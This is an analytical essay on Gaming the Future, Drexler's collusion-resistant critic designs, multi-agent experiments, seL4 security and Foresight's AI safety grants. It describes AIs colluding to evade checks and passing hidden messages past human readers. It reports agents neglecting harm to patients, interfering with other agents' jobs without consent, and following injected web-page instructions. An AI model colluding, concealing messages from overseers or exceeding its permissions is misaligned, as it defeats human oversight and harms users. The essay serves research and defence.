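Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could not survive merely by creating many equally powerful AIs with different goals. As McCluskey explains points 34 and 35, the AIs might cooperate well enough to function as one. In the ideal case for them, they would read each other's code, agree on a division of the future that gives each at least what it could expect from conflict, and adopt shared goals that reflect the deal. They could then respect every check and balance among themselves without being restrained in how they treat humans.

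McCluskey expects something between this and the book's optimism. An AI might lie about which code it is running, and its values may not reduce to a formula that others can merge with their own. He also thinks AIs at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate this closely, because evolution selected humans heavily for modelling one another and developers have less reason to select AIs for it. But he expects AIs to eventually cooperate better with each other than with people. They may exchange concepts directly as neural representations, an idea he takes from Drexler, while people have to compress concepts into words. He compares people's position to that of cats, which are surprisingly good at getting individual humans to feed them and pay for their medical care but have no influence on the conversations in which owners and vets agree that cats should be spayed.

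*Gaming the Future* acknowledges some of this danger. The current online chapter warns that AIs able to verify each other's code might "out-cooperate" humans, and describes an experiment in which one AI passed another a message that human readers would miss. It mostly says that society may have to develop a remedy over time, so McCluskey's 2022 complaint that the book gives little advice on preventing collusion still seems fair.

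The authors suggest that a world run for a single set of goals would repeat the failures of Soviet planning. McCluskey also argues that people shouldn't count on a coalition of AIs being inefficient, because it could agree on its goals and let its members decide how to pursue them. He points out that companies give employees shares so that everyone wants the same thing, and can then supervise them less. Protestants, too, shared goals such as avoiding hell with little central control.

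For a remedy, McCluskey turns to section 20 of Drexler's report, which concerns superintelligent systems that answer questions. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Engineers can arrange the opposite:

- Several different systems propose answers, and different critics examine them, so that a single critic can expose a deception.
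- Proposers and critics have competing objectives.
- Each system is a fixed copy with no memory of earlier tasks, so it can't build up trust or return a favour.
- Each system receives the information its task requires and little about the wider situation.

Drexler considers these choices natural because most of them also improve the answers. He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, almost isolated from the world, deduce that others like them exist and decide to cooperate without communicating. He replies that such systems would also deduce that different systems exist, some of them acting as hostile judges, and would see that joint deception was risky. In the online exchange, Drexler added that deliberate diversity can "almost guarantee" that attempts at alignment between AIs will fail.

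The protection that multiple AI critics provide against deception comes mostly from their diversity. Suppose, as an invented example, that each critic would let a certain deception pass 90% of the time. Twenty critics who judge independently would all let it pass only about 12% of the time. Twenty copies of one model that always react alike would let it pass 90% of the time, no better than a single critic. An organisation that fills every role with the same general-purpose model may be much closer to the second case, even if each copy has a different job title.

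McCluskey thinks a narrow version of Drexler's claim is true and very important. But the precautions have drawbacks, and he expects a security-minded engineer to accept them gladly and a typical developer to skip the precautions. He gives a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas will give people enough time to use superintelligent advice to find a more stable solution. That is a personal guess, but his reason for doubt has grown stronger, because agents that work on a project for days need memory and shared files, two of the things Drexler would take away.

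### Two experiments with teams of agents

Even without collusion, AIs may fail to check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, across five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of the 28 true cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. That budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so they couldn't do both, and the experiment measured which goal they would sacrifice.

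Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided up the work. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. So a model's behaviour on its own, or in one kind of team, was a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

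Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members less often tested the finished program on real data, and when they did notice patients coming to harm, they less often tried to fix the problem. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where these differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. An AI system labelled the behaviours from the transcripts.

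Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Having both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

This result counts against the hope that adding more watchers will make a system safe. But the reviewers were copies of the model they were reviewing, so the experiment did not test Drexler's diverse critics. It also did not test collusion, since every agent was cooperative. The remedy only partly fits the constitutional model. An independent inspector is a familiar office in a divided government, and an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command did well in a further test on consulting proposals. But permission to change any file is close to the opposite of least privilege,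 and it leaves the team relying on one agent.

Paliskara and colleagues studied a situation closer to the one in the book, in which agents serve different people but share one resource. They ran up to five models through 77 scenarios and compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

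The coordinator's advantage does not show that people should prefer a single AI in charge. The scenarios measured how well the coordinator served everyone's requests, but the book objects to concentrated power because whoever holds it may stop serving those requests. Still, dividing power in the study's setting lost more than half of the value.

The shared budget also closely resembles the unpriced processor time that Miller and Drexler proposed to auction. Paliskara and colleagues tried team leaders and better instructions instead of a market, so their results don't show whether a market would have helped. Agents could also shut down each other's jobs, which an object-capability system would prevent unless someone had given them that power. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced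 more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, although the users whose jobs were cut did not benefit. This result is awkward for the principle of voluntary cooperation.

Drexler's limits on information may make conspiracies harder, but scattering information can also make honest work harder, as a simulated clinic illustrates. Teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents successfully handled 93% of cases when each urgent patient's details arrived in a single call. When the same kind of information came in over several calls, the teams handled 57%, while the coordinator still reached 93%.

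The best remedy varied with the setting. A leader who ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget, and teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator, even though each user kept a separate agent. In another setting, agents often placed group food orders or bookings before reading a message that contained someone's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams. The teams honoured the request in 46% of cases when they simply tried again, and in 47% when only a leader could place the order. The figure rose to 73% when the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, which is the kind of unbreakable rule that Miller and Drexler had in mind.

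## Secure software, defence and Foresight's AI safety grants

The plan for defence in *Gaming the Future* also relies on rules that software makes unbreakable. An AI that tried to seize power would have to seize particular things, such as computers, money, weapons or laboratories. In its online chapter on AI, *Gaming the Future* therefore locates the danger in "the mechanisms it - or its owners - could deploy" against people who are physically or digitally exposed. The book calls for defences that hold however intelligent the attacker is.

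In their example, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, an AI hides copies of itself on thousands of badly protected computers, takes control of millions more, empties the bank accounts it finds there, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. The authors point out that criminals of ordinary intelligence can already do all of this. Attacks have stayed limited partly because a person had to find each vulnerability and write the code to exploit it, but software can increasingly do both. They conclude that the world must be safe against cyberwar before it can be safe from AI.

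The argument covers power that an AI takes by force or theft. It applies less well to power that people hand over, such as the considerable power a company gives an AI agent by letting it run the company's finances.

### Watchers that watch each other

Physical defence has to avoid two disasters. Cheaper biotechnology, armed drones and eventually molecular manufacturing could let a handful of people kill millions. A world government powerful enough to stop them would attract people who want that power, and if it failed, everything would fail with it. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, the online chapter 7, proposes "active shields" and, in a footnote, credits the idea to *Engines of Creation*.

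An active shield is a network of sensors and machines that detects attacks and responds automatically, as white blood cells respond to an infection. Sensors would collect encrypted data about the use of dangerous technology. Software would search the data without revealing it to anyone, and would raise an alarm only if it met criteria the parties had agreed on beforehand. The authors borrow a comparison with sniffer dogs, which react to explosives in a bag and reveal nothing else. Robots would then stop the attack. Many parties would own parts of the shield, and if one party's robots attacked without cause, the others would work together to shut them down.

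Detection would be very hard. Suppose that 80 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and that the shield catches all of them but also flags one innocent person in a million. The shield would then raise about 8,000 false alarms, a hundred for every real one. People would have to check each alarm before the robots acted, so the shield would lose much of its speed.

*Gaming the Future* raises several objections to its own proposal. The parties can't see one of their number secretly copying private data the way they can see a robot attack someone. Whoever completes a shield first gains a military advantage, so rivals have a reason to strike before it is ready, and the book admits it has "no simple answer" to this. It also raises the fear that an active shield would itself be "a permanent military takeover". No one could opt out of monitoring that reaches into private homes,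 which is hard to reconcile with voluntary cooperation. The book still argues for trying, on the grounds that governments will probably automate surveillance and enforcement anyway, with weaker controls or none.

The best historical example in *Gaming the Future* suggests that governments may decline the controls it proposes. ThinThread, a prototype at the US National Security Agency, would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause. The agency dropped it and used a system without those protections. A smaller proposal in the same chapter looks more achievable. Every machine capable of killing people would carry a recorder, and its footage would become public after a fixed delay. *Gaming the Future* would accept a delay of twenty years at first and negotiate a shorter one later.

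### Software that a clever attacker cannot break

A boundary in software can be perfect, unlike a physical wall, which gives way to enough force. *Gaming the Future* argues that security problems start with the openings programmers make in those boundaries so that programs can work together.

On most computers, each file has a list of the accounts that may use it, and a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. A program that only needs to sort a list can therefore delete any file its user can delete. *Gaming the Future* compares this to giving a courier the keys to the house instead of handing over the parcel. Object-capability security enforces least privilege by giving each program references only to what it needs for its task.

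The authors picture the total risk as a table with a row for each program and a column for each valuable resource. A square is red if that program could damage that resource. If ten programs can each damage any of twenty databases, the table has 200 red squares. If each program needs only two of those databases, least privilege reduces the number to 20.

The authors recommend doing this at every level, from networks of machines down to single functions, because the reductions multiply. In their illustration, each level removes a ninth of the remaining red, so ten levels would leave 31% and twenty would leave 9%. They stress that nobody knows how to measure the real quantities. Old software also limits the gain, because a secure system can confine an old program as a whole but can't divide up the powers inside it.

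They would put seL4 at the bottom of the system. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Its developers have a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. Further proofs show that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from reading or changing anything they have no capability to reach. The authors add that a team of testers who tried to break in made no progress towards an exploitable flaw.

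This is what it means for security not to depend on the attacker's intelligence. If the proof and its assumptions hold, a superintelligence can no more find a message that makes the kernel break its specification than it can find two odd numbers with an odd sum. But a good deal lies outside the proof:

- **Hardware.** The proof assumes that the processor works as designed. It doesn't cover faults, information that leaks through the timing of operations, or hidden backdoors, which the authors think US intelligence has probably already demanded from chipmakers.
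- **Configuration.** The system's designers decide which program holds which capability. If they give a calendar program access to the payroll, the kernel will let it read the payroll.
- **Users.** An attacker can trick a person into handing over a capability, just as people now hand over passwords.
- **AI agents with broad permissions.** An agent that reads someone's mail, browses the web and pays bills needs access to all three. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them, the kernel sees only an authorised payment.

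A more intelligent attacker will be better at exploiting all of these gaps. The book's claim therefore holds for the kernel, but not for a whole system that includes people and AI agents.

Adoption is a further problem. *Gaming the Future* predicts that even after a major breach, people will put more effort into accepted techniques that cannot make today's "insecurable" software safe. A small company can safely copy everyone else's weak security, because bigger companies are more attractive targets, and by the time it is big it can afford to manage the damage. The book's hope is that secure systems will grow inside existing ones, rather than replace the world's software at once, for example by running ordinary Linux programs in a sealed compartment on seL4. Miller has worked on this since 2007, when he joined the committee that sets the standard for JavaScript, the main programming language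 of the web, to make the language support object capabilities.

### The grants from 2023 to 2026

When Duettmann posted the simplified book in October 2024, she wrote that it provides context for Foresight's AI grants, which had begun in August 2023. The institute invited proposals on brain emulation and related neurotechnology, computer security and cryptography for AI, and safe multipolar scenarios.

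The Foresight Institute planned to give about $1 million a year. By the time it asked for further donations on the funding site Manifund, it had given $440,000 to 10 projects and had run out of money for 12 more that it thought deserved support. It told donors that a fifth of their money would go to administration, including evaluating the grants' impact. It also said there were two likely ways to fail. The projects might disappoint, or the three areas might turn out not to matter for AI safety.

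In its first call, Foresight already used the book's vocabulary, asking for scenarios with "pareto-preferred and positive-sum dynamics" and for ways to tackle principal-agent problems. It also went further than the book by offering to fund research on scenarios that avoid collusion and deception. A year earlier, McCluskey had complained that the book lacked advice on collusion.

The Foresight Institute announced the Norm Hardy Prize alongside the grants. It awards $10,000 a year for work on usable security, such as designs that make the secure way to do something the easy way. The prize addresses one of the four gaps in seL4's protection, the one that concerns users. Miller's company Agoric and the software company Protocol Labs sponsored it. Hardy was a pioneer of capability-based operating systems, known for describing the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing powers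 it legitimately holds. An AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page is a modern example.

In late 2024, the Foresight Institute added a fourth area, the automation of research and forecasting, and put its budget at $1.5 million to $2 million a year. In the security area, it now sought work on "POLA", another name for least privilege, and on "SeL4-inspired systems". This call matches the book's security chapter more closely than any other. Drexler deserves some credit for this through the 1988 papers, but Miller did far more of the later work on capabilities, and others developed seL4.

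By mid-2025 the Foresight Institute was giving $5 million a year and had replaced its general invitation to apply with 39 specific requests. One was for "Pareto-preferred coordination agents", meaning AI systems that find, negotiate and enforce deals that benefit people and other AIs. The rules in Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) allowed grants from $10,000 to over $300,000 and excluded general research on AI alignment. Foresight explained that many other funders focus on alignment, while it wanted to strengthen human abilities and secure how people and AIs cooperate. This fits the view in *Gaming the Future* that AIs' goals matter little where all cooperation is voluntary. If that view is wrong, Foresight has excluded the most important research, although other funders support it.

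Brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a brain as software, does not come from Drexler's work on AI. Foresight hopes that emulated minds would share human values because they would be based on human brains. The closest idea in the book is the suggestion that people should strengthen their own position instead of weakening AI. Drexler's services model conflicts with emulation, because an emulated person would have lasting goals of their own.

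Later in 2025, the Foresight Institute told applicants in *Secure AI Grant* that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects that quarter. It then marked its fortieth anniversary by launching two hubs, in Berlin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which offer grants, office space and computing power. Their seven areas still included security and cooperative AI, but also longevity and molecular nanotechnology.

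The 2026 call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October. It had three parts:

- Local computing, meaning machines that individuals or communities physically own.
- Coordination and accountability, including AI insurance and "decentralized alignment".
- Science done mainly by AI, including automated nanotechnology, brain emulation and biostasis, the preservation of bodies for later revival.

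Typical grants were $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight expected reviews to take about three months, which puts the results in early 2027.

Security no longer has its own heading in this call, and the overview mentions neither least privilege nor seL4. Foresight now puts more weight on who controls computing power, which is still a concern about singletons. The third part returns to the institute's beginnings, since *Engines of Creation* dealt with both molecular machines and biostasis. The programme has therefore moved away from the work on secure software that Drexler and Miller began and towards Drexler's early work on technology.

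### Who received the money

Several of Foresight's past grantees are connected to the book. They include Miller, listed under Agoric, and Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, who led the development of seL4. Heiser also appears in Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Cyber Threats*, a recording of the book club's session on the computer security chapter. Another grantee, Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, worked on the experiment with hidden messages between AIs described in the online chapter 9. That chapter also explains Andrew Trask's method for training AI on encrypted data, and his organisation, OpenMined, received a grant.

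These close ties make the link between the book and the grants hard to doubt, but they also raise the question of whether Foresight mostly funds people who already agree with it. However, the list includes prominent researchers with no obvious tie to the book, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Foresight sends promising proposals to technical advisers.

Two grantees have published work that fits the programme's aims well. De Witt's review of open problems in multi-agent security, which Foresight announced in its 2025 newsletter, classifies possible threats. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and nine co-authors wrote a 2025 paper on CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents against hidden instructions. CaMeL uses a separate interpreter to enforce rules about where data may go (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025). If a web page instructs an agent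 to send a customer list to a stranger, the language model may be fooled, but the interpreter will still block the transfer if the rules forbid it. CaMeL therefore partly closes the last of the four gaps in seL4's protection.

The effect of Foresight's money is less clear. The newsletter doesn't credit de Witt's review to the grant, and Tramèr's place on the list doesn't show that Foresight paid for CaMeL. Both cases are better evidence that Foresight picks capable people than that its grants caused the results.

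### A larger fund and its list of earlier work

Much larger funders have since supported research on the safety of AI systems that deal with each other. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation offered $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting agents that belong to different people or organisations. A single project could receive up to $1 million, ten times the top of Foresight's typical grant range that year.

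The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, names three recent papers as its inspiration and lists thirteen earlier works on which they build, "among many others". Two of the thirteen are Drexler's report on AI services (2019) and *The Ecology of Computation* (1988), the volume edited by Bernardo Huberman in which the three agoric papers appeared. Huberman and others also wrote chapters in that volume, so the reference doesn't show that the organisers had Miller and Drexler in mind.

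*Distributional AGI Safety* is one of the three papers that inspired the fund. The paper, by five authors at Google DeepMind, argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which is general by itself. It proposes making the network safe by designing the market in which the agents trade. Several of its tools also appear in the 1988 papers or in the book. Agents would earn reputations, put down a deposit they forfeit for bad work, and get only the access their registered role requires.

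Tomašev and colleagues want more central control than Miller and Drexler did. They would cut the market off from the open internet except through monitored channels, register every agent to a legal owner, and halt trading automatically when activity looks dangerous. They acknowledge that any human or AI who took control of these systems could use them against everyone else. This risk is the main objection to central power in *Gaming the Future*.

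Tomašev and colleagues also correct, apparently unintentionally, the 1988 claim that activity inside a computer need not pollute. They describe an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. They suggest a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that adds something new. The memory rent that Drexler and Miller proposed would charge the agent for the space it used, but not for slowing other agents' searches or making them less accurate.

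Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's 2019 report, along with three other works, for the idea that general intelligence could be distributed across a network. They cite neither Huberman's volume nor any of the agoric papers. The similarities may come from economics, since they cite Arthur Pigou on taxing harm to others and George Akerlof on markets where buyers can't judge quality. But a missing citation doesn't rule out influence. For example, their economic case for many agents rests on scarcity and dispersed knowledge, and they don't cite Hayek, even though dispersed knowledge is a central theme of his work.
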